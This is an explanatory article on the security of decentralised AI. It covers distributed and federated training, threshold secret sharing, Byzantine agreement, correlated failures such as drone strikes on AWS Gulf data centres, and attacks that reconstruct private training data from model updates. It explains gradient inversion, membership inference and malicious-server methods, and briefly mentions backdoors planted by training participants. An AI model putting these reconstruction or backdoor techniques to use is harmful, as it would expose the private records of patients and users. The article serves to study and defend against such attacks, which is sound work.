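# Security and resilience of decentralised AI: data, compute and model weights

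## What can be decentralised, and what security means here

Decentralised artificial intelligence (AI) refers to AI systems whose data, computing machines or trained models are held by many parties instead of one company. Examples include hospitals that train a shared diagnostic model without pooling their patient records, volunteers who lend graphics cards to a joint training run, and people who download a published model and run it at home. Most leading AI systems are centralised, with one company gathering the data, training the model in data centres it owns or rents, and keeping the result on its own servers. Advocates say decentralisation protects AI against theft, tampering and outages, while critics say it creates more places to attack and removes the means of correcting problems. Whether it improves security depends largely on what a design decentralises and on the type of harm.

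### How a model learns and answers

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The numbers are random before training. The volunteer project CrowdGPT released its model *Crowd-v1* in this state, with about 657 million random weights, for members' computers to download and train together.

Training gives the weights useful values through many small corrections. The computer takes a batch of text, uses the current weights to predict each word fragment from the text before it, and compares its predictions with the real text. It then calculates the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how fast the error would grow if that weight increased slightly. To lower the error, it moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, from w to w − ηg, where w is the current weights, g is the gradient and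 η sets the step size. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the number of these steps at about 235,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights.

Training a model on one chip would take far too long, so developers split the work across many machines. In the usual arrangement, data parallelism, N machines each hold a full copy of the model and a different slice of the data. Each machine computes a change to the weights, called an update. The updates are then combined, a step called aggregation, and every copy of the model is changed by their average, (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N)/N. Much of the security problem comes from this arrangement. A machine computes its update from its data, so someone who reads the update may learn something about the data. Every update also goes into the average, so a participant who sends a false one changes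 the model for everyone.

Inference means running the finished model to get an answer, without changing its weights. A machine doing this needs the weights in memory and ordinarily handles the question and the answer in readable form. Several machines can also share the work, each holding a few of the model's layers and passing intermediate results to the next. *Beyond Training* (2026) names Petals and Bittensor among the networks that split a single request this way across untrusted machines in different places.

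Training and inference have become less distinct. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that developers finish "reasoning" models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem and a scoring rule ranks them before the weights change. There can be up to 1,000 generating passes for each correcting pass. A contributor can therefore help to train a model by running it and sending back text, without computing a gradient. INTELLECT-2, a model from the startup Prime Intellect, used more than 800 machines for this kind of training, according to Epoch AI.

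### Location, ownership and control

Data, compute and weights can each be decentralised without the other two. Federated learning decentralises the data, which stays with its owners while they send updates to a coordinating server. A pool of volunteers' graphics cards decentralises the compute, though every card may be working on the same public text. A company that publishes its weights distributes copies of a model that it may have trained entirely itself. It also matters where each of the three is located, who owns it and who controls it, meaning who can decide what happens to it. People often assume that answering one of these questions answers the others.

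Data is the clearest case. On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry. He could not guarantee that French citizens' data in the company's European data centres would stay out of reach of US agencies, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. The data was in the European Union, but the company holding it was also subject to American law.

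In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their total investment value, and 56% of the value among projects reported to have AI uses. A state may claim jurisdiction over data centres on its territory or those its companies operate, so a government that builds at home may still share jurisdiction with the United States. The 48% is a rough figure because it uses investment as a proxy for computing capacity, and the researchers could not identify an operator for projects making up 36% of the value. They also stress that a legal claim does not by itself give a state control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*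 (2026) defines control in practical terms as the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it, validate those decisions and act on them.

Weights are different because they are easy to copy. The developer may legally own them and attach a licence, but anyone with a complete set can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards, and the developer has no technical way to recall that copy. The weights can also be split across machines so that no participant needs to hold the whole model, as in work by the startup Pluralis Research that Epoch AI describes. Control then lies with whoever can direct the network or collect the parts.

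It can be disputed who controls a decentralised network. Bittensor is a blockchain-based network that pays participants in its own token for AI work. One of its best-known projects was Covenant AI, which used the network to train a model with 72 billion weights. Covenant left in April 2026, and its founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves kept effective control of the network and had cut off token payments to Covenant. Steeves responded without addressing the claims, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare was a party to the dispute, and his allegation about Steeves may be unfair. But The Block also reports that three people managed the signing keys for network upgrades, which is a small group to hold that control in a network promoted as having no single master.

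### Distributed and decentralised training

Kryś and colleagues propose distinguishing two ways of training a model in many places at once, which policy discussions often conflate. In distributed training, a central entity coordinates machines at physically distant sites. In decentralised training, a community provides the machines and no central entity coordinates the run. Kryś and colleagues place the possibilities on a grid, with the number of parties contributing compute on one axis and the number of places where the compute is located on the other.

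| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Centralised: Grok 3 (xAI) | Distributed: GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
| Many parties | No known example | Decentralised: INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) |

The motives differ too. A large company distributes its training mainly because of electricity. Five gigawatts is hard to find in one place and easier to find across several counties or states, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. In slides for their paper, Kryś and colleagues attribute decentralised training mainly to ideology, such as a commitment to open source or a wish to prevent concentrations of power.

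Both rely on the same technical advance, which lets copies of a model train without synchronising after every batch. Kryś and colleagues give an example in which a batch takes 4 seconds to process and synchronising over the internet takes 60. If the machines synchronise after every batch, they spend 4 of every 64 seconds on useful work, or 6.25%. If they synchronise after every 500 batches, the figure rises above 97%.

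INTELLECT-1 fits the grid better than it fits the definition. It had many contributors on several continents, but Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training protocol was fully decentralised as of 2025. A run can remain centralised in two ways. With algorithmic centralisation, all updates pass through one server. With operational centralisation, an organising layer tells each machine what to do and tracks its status. Psyche, a training network designed by the startup Nous Research, has the second kind despite its peer-to-peer design. Its coordinator is a program on a blockchain rather than a company server, and Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes it as an authority for the state of the training run. The run still has a centre, so it matters who can change the program.

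The term "decentralized" has no settled meaning. Epoch AI applies it both to one company's linked data centres and to volunteers pooling compute over the internet, so readers can easily mistake a claim about one for a claim about the other. The two differ greatly in scale. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousand times less compute than frontier models. The grid classifies projects by who supplies the machines and where the machines are, but not by who holds the data or the weights. It would therefore put hospitals in a federated project in the same corner as INTELLECT-1, even if a single server combined all the hospitals' updates.

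### What counts as secure, and against whom

Computer security traditionally covers three properties. Confidentiality means keeping private information secret, such as patient records, a user's questions or unpublished weights. Integrity means that nobody tampers with the data, updates, weights or answers. Availability means that the service keeps working. A design can easily improve one at the expense of another. Copying the weights to a hundred machines improves availability if the machines do not all fail together, but it gives a thief a hundred places to steal them from. Hiding each participant's update from the server protects confidentiality but makes a corrupted update harder to find.

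Two further properties matter for AI systems, though not everyone would count them as part of security. Auditability means that someone other than the operator can establish what data went into a model, what code ran and which weights produced an answer. Control, as defined above, includes being able to correct the system, restrict its use or shut it down. A system can do well on the three traditional properties and badly on these two. For example, a model that nobody can steal, corrupt or switch off is a problem if it was dangerous from the start.

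These properties mean little unless the attacker is specified. An outsider has no role in the system and must break in, listen on the network or flood it with traffic. A curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the updates it receives. A court order can lead an honest operator to do the same, which was the French senators' worry. A Byzantine participant may do anything, including lying, colluding with others or behaving well until a critical moment. The name comes from a thought experiment about generals besieging a city, some of whom are traitors. A dishonest machine owner rents out or lends hardware, then reads customers' questions, copies the weights or runs a cheaper model than the customer paid for.

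*A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, a paper from the MIT Media Lab by Singh, Lu and colleagues, lists free riders alongside malicious attackers. Free riders take the benefits of the shared system and contribute nothing. They may not intend to harm the model, but a network that pays for work it cannot check will attract them. One party can also play several of these roles at once, and a defence against the curious server may do nothing about the Byzantine participant, or may even protect it.

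### The case for decentralising

Singh and colleagues illustrate the risk of one organisation holding everything with breaches of central stores of personal data, such as the theft of nearly seven million people's data from the genetic-testing company 23andMe. They argue that one compromised component is less likely to cause a catastrophe if responsibility and control are spread across many entities. Kryś and colleagues describe a corresponding benefit for availability. In a peer-to-peer training run, the failure of one graphics card does not stop the work, because the network rearranges itself and a replacement can get what it needs from its peers.

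Another argument for decentralised training is that it can use data no central developer will ever receive. Hospitals, banks and individuals hold records that they are unwilling or not allowed to hand over. If a model is trained where the records are kept, their owners can contribute without sharing them. Kryś and colleagues give private conversations, car telemetry and CCTV footage as examples, and add that countries could cooperate on a model without sending data across their borders. This argument is as much about usefulness as about security, and it assumes that the model updates the owners send out reveal little about the records.

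Another reason to decentralise AI is to spread power more widely. Singh and colleagues think it unreasonable that a small group of people should decide how AI serves the rest of the world. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, a 2026 proposal for training models on consumer machines, treats concentrated compute as the bottleneck. On this view, networks of small actors can also build capable models if training can be split into pieces that ordinary hardware can handle.

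### The case against

Singh and colleagues, who advocate decentralised AI, concede that attacks on training become harder to handle without an overseeing authority. Malicious participants can try to reconstruct other people's training data or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger, and anonymity lets them avoid being held accountable. When something goes wrong, it is less clear where the fault lies. Singh and colleagues also warn that decentralised systems tend to become centralised again, as cryptocurrency did when a few large exchanges came to dominate it, so users could still end up depending on a few powerful operators.

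For people who work on AI governance, the most serious objection to decentralised AI is that it lacks an off switch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that if peers coordinate directly, a regulator has no single point of control to target. Kryś and colleagues regard this as a bigger step than the release of open weights. Anyone can download open weights, but running a large model at scale still takes specialised machines, most of them in central clusters where a government can intervene. A true peer-to-peer network might not need those clusters. Rules that apply only to large training runs face a related difficulty. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that developers could spread a run over sites too small to register.

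The two sides disagree less about the facts than one might expect. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* observes that governing AI through compute works because compute is concentrated and easy to detect, and it presents decentralised training as a direct attack on that bottleneck. Without a centre, a network has no single point where an attacker could disable it or a regulator could shut it down. Whether that counts as resilience or a hazard depends on who might want to stop the system, and why.

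## How copying and splitting change the odds of failure

Suppose a company wants to protect a model's weights by spreading them among several holders. It could give each holder a full copy or a different piece. Both arrangements are more decentralised than a single server, but they change the risks in opposite directions.

### Five holders

Suppose there are n holders, and each has a probability p of being breached over some period, such as a year. In a breach, a thief reads whatever the holder has. For simplicity, suppose each holder also has the same probability p of losing what it holds, perhaps in a fire. Assume for now that holders fail independently, so a failure at one doesn't change the probability of a failure at another.

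With full copies, a thief needs to breach only one holder. The chance that all n holders avoid a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of a leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The weights are lost only if every holder loses its copy, which has a chance of pⁿ. With five holders and p = 0.05, the chance of a leak is 0.23 and the chance of total loss is about one in three million. With a single holder, both chances would be 0.05, so copying almost removes the risk of loss but makes a leak more than four times as likely.

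A five-way split reverses the two figures if all the pieces are needed. A thief must breach all five holders, but losing any one piece ruins the whole. This assumes that a few pieces are useless without the rest, which is not true of a file simply cut into fifths, because a thief with four pieces has four-fifths of the file.

A threshold scheme lies between the two. Any k of the n pieces recover the secret, and fewer than k reveal nothing. A leak takes at least k breaches. Permanent loss takes at least n − k + 1 losses, because fewer than k pieces then remain. The probability that at least m of n holders fail is

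P(at least m) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from n. In a 3-of-5 scheme, a leak and a loss each take three failures, so both have probability 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.0012.

| Arrangement (p = 0.05) | Chance of a leak | Chance of total loss |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Five full copies (k = 1) | 0.23 | 0.0000003 |
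| 2-of-5 scheme | 0.023 | 0.00003 |
| 3-of-5 scheme | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| 4-of-5 scheme | 0.00003 | 0.023 |
| Five-way split (k = 5) | 0.0000003 | 0.23 |

The 3-of-5 scheme is about 40 times safer than one holder on both counts, provided that the single holder is no better at security than each of the five. A specialist that kept each risk at 0.001 would do slightly better than the whole scheme. If p is above one half, adding holders to a majority scheme makes failure more likely. Comparing a professional data centre with a group of volunteers therefore depends as much on p as on n.

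### Shamir's scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them, but no fewer, can open. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

His own solution uses curves. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a curve whose equation has highest power k − 1. Whoever deals out the shares draws a random curve of this kind that meets the vertical axis at the secret, then gives each holder a different point on it.

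In a 2-of-3 scheme with the secret 5, the dealer picks a random slope, say 4, which gives the line q(x) = 5 + 4x. The dealer works modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after division by 11, so every number lies between 0 and 10. The three shares are q(1) = 9, q(2) = 2 (from 13) and q(3) = 6 (from 17). If the first two holders combine their shares, they can calculate the slope as 2 − 9 = −7, which equals 4 modulo 11. Subtracting the slope from q(1) gives them q(0) = 9 − 4 = 5, which is the secret.

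The first holder knows only that the line passes through 9 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would mean a slope of 9, a secret of 1 would mean a slope of 8, and so on for all eleven possible secrets. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, all eleven remain equally likely. More computing power would not help the holder, because the share contains no information about the secret. A 3-of-5 scheme works the same way with a parabola.

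Shamir designed the scheme for cryptographic keys, and it is better to encrypt a large file and split the key than to split the file itself. The dealer can renew the shares by drawing a new curve through the same secret. A thief then cannot combine a share stolen before the renewal with one stolen after it, so frequent renewal keeps p small. But the secret is exposed whenever someone uses it. In Shamir's example of a company that signs its cheques digitally, the signing machine rebuilds the key from three executives' shares and holds the whole key until it has signed the cheque and destroyed the key.

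The threshold also determines who can use the secret and who can block its use. In a 3-of-5 scheme with one share each, any three holders can use the secret, and any three can block its use by withholding their shares. One person can also hold several shares, so a threshold of three does not always require three people to agree. Shamir gives the example of a company that could give its president three shares, which would let the president sign alone.

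The basic scheme does not protect against a holder who lies. If the second holder in the example hands over 3 instead of 2, the first two holders calculate a secret of 4 and have no sign that anything went wrong. Adding the third holder's value would show that the points 9, 3 and 6 do not lie on one line. But any two of those points fit a line, so the group still could not tell which holder had lied.

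### When some parties lie

A dishonest party can also tell different people different things. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out how many honest parties are needed to cope with this. In their problem, a commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent.

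Three generals cannot manage this if one is a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant says he heard "retreat". The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander sent conflicting orders, so he must obey the commander in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey the order he heard. If the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

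A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the order he received, and each then follows the majority of the three reports. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal one still has two true reports and one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. In general, coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals. The number of messages also rises quickly. Lamport and colleagues' algorithm takes 9 messages for one traitor among four generals, and 156 for two among seven.

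By this rule, five parties can tolerate only one liar. If each has a 0.05 chance of turning dishonest, the chance of two or more liars is 0.023, about twenty times the chance of a leak or a loss in the 3-of-5 scheme. The same five parties can therefore protect a secret well but still be poor at agreeing on a message.

The bound applies when a party can misreport what it heard without detection. Lamport and colleagues show that if everyone signs their messages and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. If a commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants discover that he is a traitor when they compare them.

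However, agreement does not make the message true. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their method can at most ensure every processor uses the same ones. In AI training, a network's machines could all agree on which update a participant sent, even if that update contains a backdoor. The bound is also based on the number of parties, so it offers little protection in a network where one person can sign up under many names.

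### Failures that arrive together

The calculations so far assume that the holders fail independently. But a single event, such as a flaw in software they all run, could make all five fail together. If this common-cause failure has a 1% chance of happening, and P is the chance of failure without it, the new chance is 0.01 + 0.99P. For the 3-of-5 scheme, the chance of failure rises from 0.0012 to about 0.011, nearly ten times as high. The chance of losing all five full copies rises from 0.0000003 to 0.01, more than thirty thousand times as high.

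Adding holders barely helps when they share a serious weakness. A 5-of-9 scheme would cut the chance of independent failure to about 0.00003, but the 1% event would keep the overall chance of failure at about 0.01. Removing the shared weakness does much more good than recruiting extra holders.

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made the best-known argument about shared weaknesses in *CyberInsecurity*, warning that dependence on Microsoft Windows had created a monoculture, like a field planted with a single crop. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and worms such as Slammer could spread quickly because almost all computers had the same flaws. Geer and colleagues argued that redundancy works well against random faults, but that extra computers with the same vulnerabilities don't help against an attack that can reach them all. They recommended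 using several kinds of system. A trade association that had already warned about software monopolies during the American antitrust case against Microsoft published the report, but said the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

Others objected to the cost of diversity. In *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange with Geer, Dave Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their fleets to make them cheaper to buy, run and maintain, rather than flying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one.

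In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, found three flaws in its reasoning. First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, defences and networks. The Storm worm, for example, infected between 1 and 10 million machines out of more than a billion possible victims. Second, experts can lock down one system better than less skilled staff can manage two. Third, using two systems provides little diversity and exposes a network to attacks on either one. Geer later granted in ACM Queue that having all computers alike and having them all different each have advantages.

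*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Fred Schneider, 2008) reports the conclusions of a workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to give its desktop computers nearly identical software. The workshop concluded that standardising helps against attacks on badly configured machines, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully, but makes attacks on flaws in the software itself more damaging, because one flaw then affects every machine. It recommended adopting the standard software but adding artificial diversity, for example by randomly rearranging each program's layout in memory. An attack written for one layout will then often crash the program instead of taking it over. This protects confidentiality and integrity but reduces availability, and it works only with some probability.

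The two sides are partly worried about different kinds of failure. Suppose five holders of full copies run identical software, and a flaw with probability 0.05 exposes either all of them or none. The chance of a leak is then 0.05, compared with 0.23 for five independent systems. But if the flaw lets an attacker delete the copies, the chance of losing everything is also 0.05, compared with 0.0000003 for independent systems. Identical software therefore reduces the risk of a leak, which takes only one breach, but increases the risk of total loss, which requires breaching every holder. In a 3-of-5 scheme, diverse software reduces both risks, because the scheme can survive two leaks or two losses.

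Computers in a decentralised AI system can share the same risks even when they have different owners. If a thousand volunteers run the same training program on the same make of graphics card, a single flaw in the program or the card could affect them all.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

Physical sites can have common causes of failure too. Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides its cloud regions into availability zones, physically separate data centres that can back one another up. According to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026), the zones are meant to cope with local failures such as a fire or a power cut. Customers are responsible for keeping their own backups further away.

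On 1 March 2026, during Iran's retaliation for US and Israeli attacks, "objects" struck one of AWS's three zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. The fire department then shut off both the building's main power and its backup generators, according to an AWS statement quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

By the next day AWS was attributing the damage to drones, which it said had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and damaged one in Bahrain by striking close to it. Two of the three UAE zones were badly impaired. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) reports that the third UAE zone kept running, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the damaged zones. Recovery plans that relied on several zones in the region failed. Christian lists three large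 banks and the ride-hailing and delivery service Careem among the businesses affected.

If each zone had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given month, the chance of losing at least two of the three would be about three in a million. That calculation is little use when an enemy chooses the targets. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on the Bahrain site was deliberate and meant to reveal the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. AWS declined to comment on the claim. All the zones had the same owner and lay within reach of the same drones, so an enemy with the motive and means to attack one could also attack the others.

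Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again in late March, and the loss of a second zone in April took it completely offline, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in the UAE zone hit first. It said the damage in Bahrain had "exceeded" what its multi-zone services could withstand, so spreading data across zones there was not enough to protect it. Work continued on the other two UAE zones, and customers who had spread their data across that region still had a chance of recovering it.

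In a statement quoted by Haranas (2026) in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, AWS said most customers had resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible. This is AWS's own account, and CircleID reports in *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss in Bahrain* that the company has not disclosed how much data was lost or how many customers lost it.

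Government agencies, banks and healthcare providers are often subject to data residency rules, which require them to keep data inside the country. Christian explains that customers bound by these rules could not legally switch to a working region abroad and had to wait out the disruption. The rules are meant to keep data under national control, but they also expose every copy to a war in that country. Christian thinks governments may eventually have to allow foreign backups. That would make the data easier to recover, but would also bring it within reach of another country's courts.

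## Federated learning and what shared updates reveal

Because federated learning leaves training data with its owners, a thief who breaks into one hospital or phone gets only that owner's records. But the server's operator, or anyone who breaks into the server, can also learn about the data from the updates that owners send.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to use the data on people's phones to improve features such as text entry, but much of it was too private or too large to upload.

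### One round of federated averaging

The standard method, federated averaging, works in rounds. The server sends the current model to a group of clients, which are the phones or institutions that hold the data. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, suggest that a round might involve 10,000 phones out of 10 million. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the changed weights. The server then averages the returned weights, usually in proportion to how much data each client has:

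w_new = Σ (mᵢ / m) wᵢ, summed over the clients in the round,

where wᵢ stands for client i's trained weights, mᵢ is its number of examples and m is the total for the round. Suppose one of the model's weights starts at 2.0. A hospital with 300 records moves it to 2.4, and a hospital with 100 records moves it to 1.6. The new value is 0.75 × 2.4 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 2.2, which the server sends out at the start of the next round.

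If each client takes only one training step before replying, its update is a gradient. In federated averaging, clients usually take several steps, which reduces communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with this method than when they synchronised after every step. Taking several steps also affects privacy, because the server receives only their combined effect.

### How an update can expose an input

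In the simplest case, the server can recover a client's data by division. A linear unit, a basic component of a neural network, computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b from two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The bias, b, is a learned number that does not multiply any input. Suppose a client trains on the single input (3, 5), and the error signal, meaning how fast the error grows as the unit's output grows, is 0.2.

The gradient for each weight is the error signal times the input that the weight multiplies. With an error signal of 0.2 and an input of (3, 5), the weight gradients are 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, and the bias gradient is 0.2. The server can divide the weight gradients by the bias gradient to recover the client's exact input, (3, 5).

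If a second client has the input (1, 2) and an error signal of 0.3, its weight gradients are (0.3, 0.6) and its bias gradient is 0.3. If the server sees only the sums for the two clients, (0.9, 1.6) and 0.5, dividing the first by the second gives (1.8, 3.2), which is a blend of the two inputs. The same thing happens when one client trains on both examples in a single batch. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses pictures to show that a unit that responds to one image reveals that image, while a unit that responds to two reveals a mixture of them. The method recovers an original picture only if the unit is in the network's first layer.

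Updates from some models reveal training data even without the division. Bonawitz and colleagues describe a phone keyboard model that has a separate weight for each word in its vocabulary. The gradient for a word's weight is zero unless the user typed that word, so the non-zero entries in an update reveal which words the user typed recently.

### Reconstructing images

Modern networks have many layers, so an attacker usually has to search for the input instead of calculating it directly. In gradient inversion, the attacker starts with a guess, often random noise, and computes the gradient that training on it would produce. The attacker then adjusts the guess to bring this gradient closer to the one the client sent, repeating this thousands of times. The aim is to find the guess x that minimises D(g(x), g*), where g(x) is the gradient from the guess, g* is the client's gradient and D measures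 the difference between them.

Guo and colleagues tested this attack on sets of 64 images. It worked less well with larger batches, higher-resolution images, more complex networks and models that had already learned a lot. The type of network could matter more than the batch size. Reconstructions of a single image on ResNet-50 were worse than those of a batch of 64 on ResNet-18, a shallower image model.

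Taking several local steps also made reconstruction harder, but how much harder depended on whether the server had the clients' training settings. In one test, clients made five passes over their data in batches of 16. When the server had the settings and could simulate the clients' training, its reconstructions scored 0.53 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. When it treated the update as a single gradient, they scored only 0.13. Guo and colleagues consider even the higher score unsatisfactory for an attacker. But the coordinating server often chooses the training settings, so 0.53 is the safer figure to plan around.

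In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker favourable conditions, including one image per batch and knowledge of its label. They tested five modern image models at 224 × 224 pixels. The attack recovered recognisable structure from only one, Swin-T, and produced faint colours or noise for the others. Three object-detection models also resisted the attack under normal training conditions.

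Small design choices could determine whether the attack succeeded. It worked on one version of ResNet-18 but failed on another that differed only in the order of operations inside each block. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model is safe because a similar one resisted the attack.

Valadi and colleagues assumed that the server follows the protocol and has no detailed prior knowledge of what the client's images look like. Attackers with that knowledge can do considerably better. The results also cover only images, while many federated projects use other kinds of data. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model on tables of patient data to predict readmission after heart failure. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the model weights might let one participant reconstruct another's private information, and the project was not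 extended. Because the pilot used tables, we can't tell from the image experiments whether the regulator was too cautious.

### Reconstructing text

Text is easier to recover in one respect, because it consists of word fragments, or tokens, from a known vocabulary. An attacker can test whether each token fits the gradient. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) explains that DAGER, a 2024 attack of this kind, achieves near-exact recovery for fairly large batches. But the test stops distinguishing right from wrong tokens once the number of tokens in the batch is about equal to the number of values the model uses to represent each token.

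The same paper considers an attacker who is a fellow client. A client receives the shared model before and after a round, so it can work out the combined change and subtract its own contribution. The remainder mixes text from all the other clients, and earlier methods recovered no exact sentences from mixtures above DAGER's limit. The new attack removes the contribution of each sentence it recovers, which lets it recover more.

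Other recent results suggest that large batches protect text less than they once did. *SOMP* (2026) outperforms earlier text attacks on several language model families, with its biggest gains on long passages and larger batches. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that leaks can also build up over several rounds.

Sending fewer numbers does not necessarily protect training data either. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), clients train a small set of extra weights and send updates only for those. *MineGrad* (2026) tested an attack on LoRA in a simulated project with 100 users and four versions of the language models BERT and RoBERTa. The attack recovered the training text perfectly or almost perfectly. Guo and colleagues found that attacks on LoRA worked for low-resolution images but failed for high-resolution ones.

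### Detecting who was in the data

An attacker may be able to learn sensitive information without reconstructing a record. If a model was trained only on patients with a particular disease, knowing that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. Attackers use membership inference to determine whether a record was in the training data, usually by exploiting a model's tendency to make more confident predictions on examples it was trained on.

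*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (De Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) tested a membership inference attack in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Four clients had trained models to predict the colour of soybean seeds from genetic data. The attacker played a dishonest server working with one of the clients, and had to identify which client, if any, had trained on each of 73 records.

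De Carvalho Bertoli's attack combined the outputs of seven simpler attacks with the model's error on each record. It was right for 53% of the records, compared with 30% for the next-best method and about 26% for random guessing. The test favoured the attacker because each record had 125,767 genetic features and each client had few records, so the models could easily memorise them. The clients also trained for 100 passes over their data, far more than is usual in a federated round.

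A server that saves data from past rounds has more information to use in an attack. *United We Defend* (2026) describes attacks that track how quickly a model's error on a record falls from round to round, or that use other clients' updates to estimate how the model would behave if it had never trained on that record.

### When the server tampers with the model

A malicious server can send clients a model designed to leak their data. An attack called Robbing the Fed adds a layer to the front of the model, in which each unit responds only to images above its own brightness cutoff. Subtracting the gradients of two units with neighbouring cutoffs leaves only the contribution of images whose brightness lies between them. With enough units there is usually only one such image, and the server can recover it by division, as with the linear unit. Guo and colleagues recovered at least 60 of the 64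 images in a batch in every test with 1,000 units.

This attack largely removes the protection that large batches provide. However, Guo and colleagues consider it impractical because clients can notice the extra layer. Another attack, Fishing, changes only the weights so that examples of a chosen class dominate the gradient. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes that clients run statistical checks on the weights before training, and argues that malicious servers are then not a serious threat to practical systems.

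Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues (2025), in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, are less confident that clients can detect an altered model. Clients can compare the models they receive, but this does not help if the server sends everyone the same altered model. Some federated systems also give each client a different model for legitimate reasons, or send only part of the model, so the client cannot inspect the rest. In practice, the company that runs the server may also write the app that is supposed to check it.

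### Hiding updates inside a sum

The server needs only the total of the updates, and secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that gives it that total without revealing each update. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe hold the values 4, 7 and 1. Each pair agrees on a random number, called a mask: 5 for Ana and Ben, 2 for Ana and Chloe, and 9 for Ben and Chloe. In each pair, the person named first adds the mask to their value and the other subtracts it from theirs.

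| Client | Value | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | + 5 + 2 | 11 |
| Ben | 7 | − 5 + 9 | 11 |
| Chloe | 1 | − 2 − 9 | −10 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server adds the messages and gets 12, the correct total, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. In the real protocol, the clients round their updates to whole numbers and work with remainders, as in Shamir's scheme, so each message on its own looks random. To produce a weighted average, each client multiplies its update by its number of examples and also sends that number under a mask. The server then divides the total of the weighted updates by the total number of examples.

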